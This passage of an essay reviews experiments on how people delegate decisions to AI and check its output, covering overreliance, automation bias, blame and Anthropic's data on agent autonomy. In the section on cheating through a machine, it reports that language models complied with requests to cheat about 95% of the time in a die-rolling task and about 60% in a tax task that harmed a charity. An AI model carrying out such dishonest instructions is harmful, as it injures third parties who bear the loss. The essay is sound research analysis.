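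Participants were much more cautious in the stag hunt game, where the figures were 24% and 28%. Both players do best if they cooperate, but someone who cooperates alone gets almost nothing. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to cooperate but were afraid that ChatGPT wouldn't, although it always did. If that explanation is right, people held back because they underestimated ChatGPT, the opposite of the mistake that leads to over-delegation.

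Having their own money at stake did not consistently make people keep control. But the games differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of money, and the sums were small because the researchers paid each pair for only one of 14 interactions. Participants who decided for themselves also had to write a short justification, so some may have delegated to avoid writing it.

### Choosing for oneself and for others

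How much people delegate also depends on what they ask the AI to do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the United States and Britain how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas. For each of six new tasks, participants then said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. When an adviser would only draft a message that they could edit, they rejected all three 27% of the time, though the drafting tasks involved different situations.

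Three of the six tasks were personal messages: replying to someone close after a disagreement, answering a hostile public comment and apologising to a friend. The others were dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing which job candidates should advance, and removing posts from an online forum. Park and colleagues classify these as affecting other people. The table shows that participants refused to delegate them slightly more often, whereas the cost-bearer claim predicts that people would be more willing to delegate them.

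| Role of the AI adviser | Refused all advisers, personal tasks | Refused all advisers, tasks affecting others |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | 11% | 13% |
| Act on the participant's behalf | 37% | 40% |

The three-point difference for acting is about 11 choices out of 363, and Park and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory. The two categories also poorly separate harm to the participant from harm to others. A clumsy apology hurts the friend as well as the sender, and the $1,000 belongs to the participant. Only the job candidates and the forum users are clearly outsiders who would be harmed by someone else's delegation.

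All the choices were hypothetical, and participants had to choose without seeing what an adviser would do. Most were still willing to let one act for them. The design of the questionnaire may partly explain this. Each question offered three advisers and one way to refuse, so someone clicking at random would have accepted an adviser three times out of four.

Medical decisions allow a more direct comparison between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people resisted care from an AI when it was for themselves, but not when they were choosing for an average person. They attribute the resistance to a belief that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient. People tend to think of themselves as unusual, so this concern applies more to their own care than to an average person's.

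People accept the machine more readily when someone else will live with the result, which seems to support the cost-bearer claim. But Longoni and colleagues' explanation doesn't require anyone to care less about others. It also leaves open which choice is the mistake. If the AI is at least as accurate as a doctor, people are choosing sensibly for the average person and badly for themselves. They would then be delegating too little when the outcome falls on them, rather than too much when it falls on others.

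People seem more likely to delegate a choice to another person when it affects someone else. Hüholt and Szech cite *Passing the Buck* (2016), in which Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham found this effect, especially when all the options are bad, and found that people care less about the delegate's expertise than about whether the delegate can take over the responsibility. This is close to the cost-bearer claim, because someone who chooses a delegate without caring about competence will often choose a poor one.

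The pattern may not carry over to AI. Hüholt and Szech also describe a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a hypothetical layoff decision. Participants who decided on their own behalf were more inclined to delegate to AI than those who decided on behalf of someone else. This is weaker evidence against the cost-bearer claim than it appears, because employees who lose their jobs suffer in both cases. In interviews, people mainly said they would delegate to ease the burden of responsibility.

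### Blame for a machine's failure

Delegating to another person can protect the delegator from blame as well as guilt. In experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), which Hüholt and Szech discuss, people who delegated a selfish decision were punished less for it. If machines offer the same protection, a delegator whose AI system harms someone will suffer less for it, so their share of the cost will be lower than it looks.

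Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For a random half, the delegate was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers, and if it was correct, a third participant received extra money.

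The affected participants could then raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to €4. They did not know what had happened, so they stated an amount for each of four cases: the decision maker used their own answers and succeeded, used their own and failed, delegated and succeeded, or delegated and failed. The computer applied the amount for the case that had occurred.

On average, people rewarded even failure. In the group with the algorithm, they gave €0.85 to someone whose own answer was wrong and €1.30 to someone whose algorithm was wrong. In the group with human delegates, the corresponding amounts were €0.73 and €0.83. The 44-cent difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the 10-cent difference in the human group was not. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may help people evade punishment.

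The evidence that machines protect delegators better than humans do is thin. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between the 44 cents and the 10 cents. Judging from the reported averages and p-values, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five if the two kinds of delegate gave equal protection. The experiment also found no significant difference in how people rewarded success.

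Participants did not clearly take advantage of whatever protection there was. In the algorithm group 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter, since it had about 75 people in each group and would have needed about 380 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points.

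A less prominent result is more informative about over-delegation. The delegates performed as well as the average participant, so delegating helped the stranger only if the participant had done worse than average. Participants' choices roughly followed this pattern. The odds that they delegated rose by about half for each additional mistake they thought they had made, so someone with an even chance of delegating would have had a 60% chance after one more suspected mistake. Participants also had a fair idea of how well they had done. Although a stranger's money depended on the choice, most people seem to have delegated when they thought it would help.

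They had some selfish reason to do so, because people who had used the algorithm earned an average of €2.70 from the affected participant if it succeeded and €1.30 if it failed. The experiment therefore resembles a weak form of liability and doesn't show what people would do if nobody could reward or punish them. Unlike the donation experiment, it has a right answer, so an observer can say that a participant who made one mistake and handed the task to an average performer delegated badly.

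Findings about guilt and responsibility are mixed. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp that used a dictator game, in which one side divides some money and the recipient has no say. People who shared the decision with a computer felt about as guilty and responsible as people who shared it with another person, and were no more selfish. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was another quarter of a point wider if the delegate was an AI. However, people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

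If delegating reduces guilt, it affects how much weight people put on others' losses, which, in the model of checking, was a fixed trait of the delegator. A person might care a good deal about a customer when answering the customer's complaint personally, but less once an agent is answering it. The weight would then be lowest for work already delegated, which is where checking matters.

### Cheating through a machine

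People can also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so a participant could gain up to 25 cents by cheating, at the researchers' expense.

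Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others gave the job to a machine, using one of three methods:

- **Rules.** Participants specified what the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- **Examples.** They chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from: an honest set, one with some exaggeration and one that contained only sixes. About 50% chose the honest set.
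- **Goals.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

The results were almost the same in two studies. In the first, with 597 people, participants in the machine groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, they could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half chose to delegate, whichever method was available.

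Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they want. Writing the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" is effectively lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and doesn't have to think much about how it makes the money.

The three percentages are not perfectly comparable, because the chance of appearing honest by choosing at random differed between methods. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random choices would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the three sets of examples. But the main findings held when the researchers measured how much participants exaggerated instead of classifying them as honest or dishonest.

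Later studies in the same paper let people give instructions in ordinary language, as they would to a chatbot. In the die-rolling task, by the participants' own description, about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the figure for explicit rules. People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans in that task, but the machines obeyed much more often. When told to cheat fully, human delegates complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied about 95% of the time in the die-rolling task and about 60% in a task about taxes. Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

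The tax task matters most here because the victim was an outsider. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and a 35% tax on whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a human to declare 85%. Using a machine therefore cost the Red Cross less than one extra cent per dollar earned. The difference was statistically reliable, but it suggests that people are only slightly more willing to harm a charity through a machine than through another person.

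After trying every option, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

These experiments study cheating, which is a different problem from over-delegation. A participant who turns the dial to "maximize profit" gets the result he wants. Checking the machine's reports would protect nobody, since he would approve them. A careless delegator, by contrast, wants the machine to get things right but doesn't take the time to make sure. A more reliable system reduces the harm that a careless delegator does, but it may only help a cheat to cheat more reliably. Making delegators pay for the harm they cause should discourage both cheating and carelessness. However, an incident report that doesn't distinguish the two would overstate how much harm comes from poor checking.

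The two are harder to tell apart when delegators have reason not to look. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Krügel and colleagues (2023) in which people failed to correct a machine's decision when the mistake benefited them. Suppose that a company's billing agent sometimes overcharges customers. A manager who asks it to increase revenue and never reads the invoices hasn't told it to overcharge anyone. But she profits from its errors, so her cost share for them is below zero, and if she checked, she would have to correct them or admit that she was cheating. This gives her reason to check less than a manager whose agent sometimes undercharges, even if both agents are equally reliable and both managers know it.

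### How close these designs come to a test

Testing the cost-bearer claim requires comparing people who bear the loss from errors with people who don't. The experiments with real money mostly place the outcome on someone else, or on both sides, and vary something other than who bears the loss. Hüholt and Szech varied the type of delegate and whether the donation was real. Feier and colleagues also varied the type of delegate, Dvorak and colleagues varied whether the other player could see the delegation, and Köbis and colleagues varied the method of instruction. None of these comparisons shows how the same people would behave if the loss were their own.

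Longoni and colleagues come closer because they compare choices for oneself with choices for another person, but they measure which care people prefer, not how carefully they check it. The studies of passing decisions to other humans also make the right comparison, and their results support the claim's direction, but they don't test delegation to AI.

Most participants kept the donation decision, and those in the puzzle experiment tended to delegate when they thought it would help the stranger. These results rule out a crude version of the claim, in which people stop caring as soon as somebody else bears the loss. The experiments also suggest that a milder version could be true, because delegating may make people feel less responsible for a loss, and people may think better of a system when doing so gives them an excuse to use it. Both effects look small in these experiments, but participants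 had only minutes to rationalise a single decision, while someone who delegates the same kind of work every day has much longer to get comfortable with it.

With a few changes, Feier and colleagues' puzzles could provide a clean test like the one with the invoice clerks. Researchers would toss a coin to decide whether a correct answer paid the participant or a stranger, and the stranger could no longer reward or punish anyone. Researchers would then count how many people in each group gave the task to an algorithm that was worse at it than they were. Bonus experiments can vary how much participants stand to lose, but they would also need a group whose answers pay a stranger to show whether it matters who bears the loss.

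## Experiments that raise what the delegator can lose

Someone who loses money when an AI system's mistake slips through has more reason to look for mistakes when the possible loss is larger. If the felt-stakes claim is right, that person will let fewer mistakes through as the possible loss grows. Researchers can test this cheaply by paying volunteers a bonus for correct answers and varying its size. These experiments can show how far self-interest improves checking, but not whether it matters who bears the loss.

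### Counting the wrong answers people accept

The usual measure is overreliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is the percentage of its correct answers that people reject.

Suppose an AI system labels 40 scans as healthy or diseased and gets 12 wrong. A reviewer accepts 5 of the 12 wrong labels, an overreliance of 42%, and overrules 7 of the 28 correct ones, an underreliance of 25%. She ends up with 28 correct diagnoses, 7 that she corrected and 21 that she left alone. Someone who accepted all 40 labels without looking would have an overreliance of 100%. That person would do much less work and also get 28 diagnoses right, though for a partly different set of patients.

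A person who rejects every AI answer scores 0% on overreliance, so a low score doesn't prove that someone checks well. A high score can also mislead, because people sometimes agree with a wrong answer by chance or make the same mistake independently. If the reviewer had misread three of those five scans before she saw the AI's labels, the AI may have caused only two of the errors.

Overreliance is also not always over-delegation, since some checks cost more than they save.

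### A fifty-fold bonus

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI is partly a choice, not just a result of the cognitive biases or misplaced trust that many researchers have blamed. In their account, people decide whether to rely on the AI by weighing the mental effort of solving the task themselves or checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right, much like the delegator in the checking model. If so, people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier or when a correct answer pays more.

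The researchers tested this with mazes that had four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and participants could accept the suggestion or choose another. In the fourth of five studies, 114 online workers worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit, while the rest also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully could find the mistake.

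Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently on the log-odds scale. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong answers at 50 cents would accept about 72% of them at one cent.

This supports the felt-stakes claim, but the design limits what it shows. One cent is poor pay for solving a huge maze, so participants who accepted the AI's answer at that rate were arguably right to. Everyone also worked at both rates, and the contrast may have encouraged people to slack off on the one-cent mazes rather than try harder on the others. The procedure also implies that each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate.

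Highlighting the route made an estimated difference of 2.47, more than two and a half times the effect of multiplying the reward by fifty. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and in another of the studies, overreliance was higher with them than with the highlighted route.

In the third study, which paid no bonus, the researchers made the mistakes obvious by switching the highlighting to blue after the route crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. The group was small, but the result suggests that people need little or no financial incentive to reject an answer they can see is wrong.

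Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions, partly because people weigh losses differently from gains. A participant who overlooked a mistake missed out on 50 cents but did not lose anything she already had.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically why even a well-informed, rational person may rely on an AI too much. Let P(AI) be the probability that the AI is right and P(H) the probability that the person would be right without it. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. A person who cares only about their own payoff accepts the AI's answer when

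P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time, a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of answering is worth 2 pence to them. Those 2 pence are a third of the reward, so the person will accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 47% of the time (80% minus 33 percentage points). If a correct answer earned 60 pence instead, the threshold would rise to 77%. Higher stakes therefore bring the threshold closer to 80%, where the person would use whichever was more accurate, their own judgement or the AI's.

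The experiment tested a different remedy, which was to pay people extra for working out the answer themselves. It gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one they saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to solve the problem on a new screen. Holstein and colleagues compared three payment schemes, each with a maximum payout of £1.80:

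- **Baseline.** Every correct answer earned 6 pence.
- **Fixed bonus.** Every correct answer earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the problem.
- **Targeted bonus.** Every correct answer earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for solving it, but the extra was available only where the AI had low confidence.

Participants accepted the AI's answer 50.5% of the time at baseline, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. These averages exaggerate the fall because the analysis gave more weight to participants whose choices varied less, such as people who almost never accepted. The separate rates for the three kinds of photograph are a better measure of the fall.

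| Photographs | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI and people do equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| People do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

The last row comes closest to measuring overreliance, and its figure fell by seven points with the fixed bonus and nine with the targeted one. The fixed bonus had its largest effect in the first row, where accepting the AI's answer would usually have been a good choice, so most of the headline fall was not a fall in overreliance.

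Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% under the baseline, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports both differences as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be far from significant in groups of 60 people. The most promising result was for photographs that people classify better than the AI, where the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would also normally fall short of significance in groups this size.

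Participants could also game the fixed bonus. If they agreed with the AI, they could click "solve", enter its answer and collect an extra 3 pence. Participants chose to solve and then gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, compared with 17% under the baseline and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest, since people who solve a problem themselves will often agree with an AI that is right. But some participants admitted entering the AI's answer for the money. The fixed-bonus group also completed the most photographs, an average of 26.9 compared with 25.4 under the baseline, although solving a problem should take longer than accepting an answer.

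None of these schemes increased what participants could lose. A participant who accepted a wrong answer under the fixed bonus missed out on 3 pence, half as much as under the baseline. The experiment mainly shows what happens when an employer rewards people for appearing to check. For example, a company that pays reviewers for each document they mark as reviewed should expect them to mark many documents, whether or not they have checked them.

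### More time, but more wrong answers accepted

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) found that people accepted more wrong answers from an AI when the stakes were higher. His participants diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 "X-rays" without help and then again with an AI's recommendations, 12 of which were wrong.

Johnson randomly assigned participants to a low-stakes or a raised-stakes group. He told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and offered them a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the raised-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and offered them £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. At the end he paid everyone the full £4.50.

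After exclusions, 24 people remained in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group. With the AI's help, people in the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the wrong recommendations (r = 0.27). If you randomly picked one person from each group, the one from the raised-stakes group would accept more of the wrong recommendations about two times in three.

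Johnson also looked at cases where a participant had first made the correct diagnosis and the AI then recommended the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds that participants stuck with their correct answer. Raising the stakes cut this effect by a factor of about three, which cancels it almost exactly, so extra time seems to have made no difference either way in the raised-stakes group. Johnson concludes that under raised stakes longer deliberation was increasingly associated with accepting the AI's mistakes, which is a stronger claim than his estimates support.

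That still counts against the idea that effort produces good checking. Johnson suggests that the images were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. Someone who traced the route in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes would eventually come to the wall, but looking at an ambiguous X-ray for another minute may only make a person less certain.

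Johnson raised the bonus and the danger to the imaginary patient together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. A participant might have deferred to the AI for fear of losing £4.50, or because overruling it seemed to risk the patient's life. The accuracy target also rose, which complicates the incentives. The description suggests that the bonus fell to zero when accuracy dropped to 60% in the low-stakes group and 75% in the raised-stakes group. If so, a participant who was right 70% of the time could have earned another 25 pence for one more correct answer in the low-stakes group, but nothing in the raised-stakes group.

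It is also unclear whether participants felt that the stakes were higher. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, which left little room for a difference to appear. With only 52 people, the difference in overreliance was barely significant, and it was contrary to Johnson's initial prediction. This result is better evidence that higher stakes can fail to reduce overreliance than that they generally increase it.

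### Having to answer for the result

Delegators can lose more than money. If they expect to explain their decisions to someone, they risk embarrassment or a damaged reputation. Psychologists have studied how this accountability affects automation bias, the tendency to follow automated cues instead of looking for other information.

Automation bias can be strong even when checking looks easy. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks that involved watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). On another six occasions it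 failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Overestimating the aid's reliability is a poor explanation for these mistakes. The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still followed it over instruments they knew to be perfect. Even with these mistakes, students who had the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, five more than students without it.

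Accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

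The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias* reports a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in which making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, from the same line of research, reports this link among both students and commercial pilots.

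An experimenter's demand for accountability may add little for pilots, who already answer for their decisions every working day. The link between felt accountability and checking also doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Even if the feeling does cause checking, that is hard to make use of, since telling the pilots they were accountable did not have the same effect.

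### Avoiding the system altogether

So far we have looked at how well people check an AI's answer once they have it. People can also respond to higher stakes by refusing to use the system, which is what the willingness brake requires.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked students to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts to serve its customers. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Each student saw one of six services. Three could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and evaluating criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

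Students avoided the algorithm more often for services with more serious consequences. The researchers had expected students to think harder about these services and choose the algorithm more often. The six services also differ in many other ways, however, and people might distrust a driverless car for reasons unrelated to how much harm it could cause.

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) varied only how much a bad decision could harm an imaginary company. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant with a 60% success rate and a computer program with a 70% success rate. For half of the students, a bad decision would slightly reduce the company's profits, and for the rest it could destroy the company. In the first group, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% in the second (p = 0.056).

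The whole increase came from the 99 business students, whose figure rose from 11.5% to 36.2%. Among the other 51 students, it fell from 30.4% (7 of 23) to 21.4% (6 of 28). The researchers note that business students may be more familiar with this kind of decision, but with groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

In both experiments, the students' pay did not depend on how serious the consequences were. They earned €4 for a success in the first experiment and €1 in the second, so the larger losses fell on imaginary customers or an imaginary company. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to serious consequences in general, not about how they protect their own money.

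If real delegators behave the same way, higher stakes discourage delegation, but the effect is fairly weak, since 69% still chose the program when the company's survival was at stake. The stakes also discouraged delegation when the program was the better system. Students who chose the consultant therefore delegated too little, lowering the chance of success by ten percentage points for the company as well as for themselves.

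Higher stakes can make people less willing to use a system without making them better at checking it. Suppose that 80 of 100 small firms let an AI agent handle their tax returns when the possible fine is small, but only 50 do so when it is large. If each firm that uses the agent still catches only half of the agent's errors, the larger fine has reduced the number of bad returns but has not made any delegated return safer. None of these experiments measured both whether people chose to use the system and how well they checked it. The students who chose between an algorithm and an expert had nothing to check afterwards, while the people in the maze and X-ray experiments had no choice about receiving the AI's answers.

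### When higher stakes improve checking

The mazes and the X-rays point in opposite directions, but a simple calculation can reconcile them. Suppose a delegator examines a fraction q of the system's answers and notices a fraction s of the errors in the answers examined. The share of errors that gets through is

1 − q·s.

Higher stakes give people a reason to examine more answers, which raises q, the share they examine. They have much less effect on s, the share of errors people catch in the answers they examine, because s depends on the task, the person's skill and how visible the errors are. If s is 95%, as it might be for a maze with a highlighted route, raising q from 50% to 90% cuts the errors that get through from about 53% to 15%. If s is 30%, the same increase cuts them only from 85% to 73%, and even examining every answer would let 70% through.

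Whether q rises at all depends on how much effort checking takes. Fifty cents may be enough to get someone to trace a route, but not to spend an hour on a maze. Larger personal stakes should therefore help most when the delegator can recognise the error and checking takes little effort relative to the possible loss.

Extra checking can also do harm, because people sometimes overrule a system that was right. The reviewer of the 40 scans corrected 7 of the system's 12 errors but made 7 of its 28 correct labels wrong. The total number of errors stayed the same only because the system was wrong 30% of the time. If she reviewed 1,000 scans at the same rates from a system that was wrong 5% of the time, she would correct about 29 of its 50 errors and introduce about 238 new ones.

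The experiments may understate the effect of large stakes, because they fixed the tools for checking in advance. Outside the laboratory, someone with a lot to lose can pay for automated tests or a second reviewer, or try the system on a copy of the data first. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' fifth study faced a small version of this choice, and gave up more of their pay for mazes with a highlighted route than for mazes with written directions. But people will only spend money on better checks if they suspect that their own are inadequate, and a reviewer who has checked a wrong answer for ten minutes and approved it has no particular reason to suspect that.

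## Usage data and incidents from AI agents working on users' own files

A developer who lets a coding agent work on her own project can lose weeks of work, far more than the 50 cents at stake in the maze experiment. Users often bear most of the harm from the agent's mistakes, so if self-interest firmly limits delegation, that limit should be visible in these cases.

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The study used two sources. Records from Claude Code show whole sessions, including when the user stepped in, but nearly all of the work is programming. Records from the service through which thousands of customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models cover a much wider range of work, but Anthropic could analyse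 only single actions, known as tool calls, and could not link them into sessions. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude classify the records instead of having people read them.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did it in more than 40%.

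Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving every step and, as they gain experience, let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful supervision. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so a user who gives up approvals has to interrupt more often to keep the same control. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 14% because they had enough help or wanted to take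 the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns, which may be enough if the agent rarely needs correcting.

The figures also don't show that the same people became more trusting. The approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have wanted an agent that runs by itself from the start. They also gain more by turning approvals off, because approving every command becomes a considerable chore over many hours of use. Average use was 20 hours a week in Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026.

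### Do users hold back more than they need to?

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, users on average delegate too little.

The median Claude Code turn, meaning the time it works before stopping, lasts around 45 seconds and has barely changed. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were giving existing models more to do. Since mid-January the longest turns have become somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

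Anthropic also compares these times with an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, because five hours is how long a person would need and the model may be much faster. Few people would leave a system unsupervised on important work if it failed half the time, so five hours is also a poor measure of how much autonomy to give it.

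Short turns don't necessarily reflect reluctance to delegate, since some tasks, such as fixing a typo, are small. Claude also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of the unused autonomy therefore comes from how Anthropic trained the model, and would remain even if every user trusted it completely.

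Data from Anthropic's own staff are more informative. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the checking model, which predicts that a sensible delegator will intervene less when the system improves, and it is evidence against the willingness brake. However, Anthropic's staff know its models unusually well, and the company benefits if its customers decide they have been too cautious.

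Even if users are too cautious on average, some may still over-delegate. Suppose that half of experienced users' sessions involve something valuable, and that these users let the agent run without asking for approval in 40% of all their sessions. That average could come from 70% of the unimportant sessions and 10% of the valuable ones, which would mean that users are much more careful when the stakes are high. It could also come from 40% of both, which would mean that the stakes make no difference. Only the first pattern would support the willingness brake.

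### Risk, autonomy and the missing cost bearer

The data from customers' agents come closer to measuring the stakes. Claude rated the risk of each action from 1 (a mistake would have no consequences) to 10 (a mistake could do substantial harm), and also rated how independently the agent was acting. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

The table shows some of the groups that scored highest on risk or autonomy. Anthropic did not record who would bear the consequences of a mistake, so the last column is a guess based on the descriptions.

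| What the agent does | Risk | Autonomy | Who would probably pay for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | Laboratory staff |
| Retrieves and displays patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | Patients |
| Deploys bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | The company and its customers |
| Trades cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | The owner of the account |
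| Watches email and alerts operators to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 | The organisation |

In these examples, agents have the least freedom where a mistake would hurt a patient or a lab worker, and a great deal of freedom where it would cost the account owner money. That is the opposite of what the cost-bearer claim predicts. But Anthropic chose the examples because they were extreme, and could not tell whether agents had carried out the trades or moved the chemicals. Privacy law may also explain why hospitals restrict agents, regardless of how a mistake would affect the hospitals.

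Few of the groups combined high risk with high autonomy, but this doesn't show that the people in charge were being cautious. Anthropic found that the vast majority of actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied much more widely, so we should expect few such groups even if risk had no influence on autonomy. For example, if 5% of groups were high-risk and half were highly autonomous, only 2.5% would be both by chance.

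About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower, though some customers may review the work later, outside the records. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. In the checking model, the first explanation means that checking takes more effort, which could reduce supervision whatever the delegator stood to lose.

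In the data, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one job. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a job with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the chance is likely to be lower for a typical job, but it could be much higher for an agent that handles customers' email.

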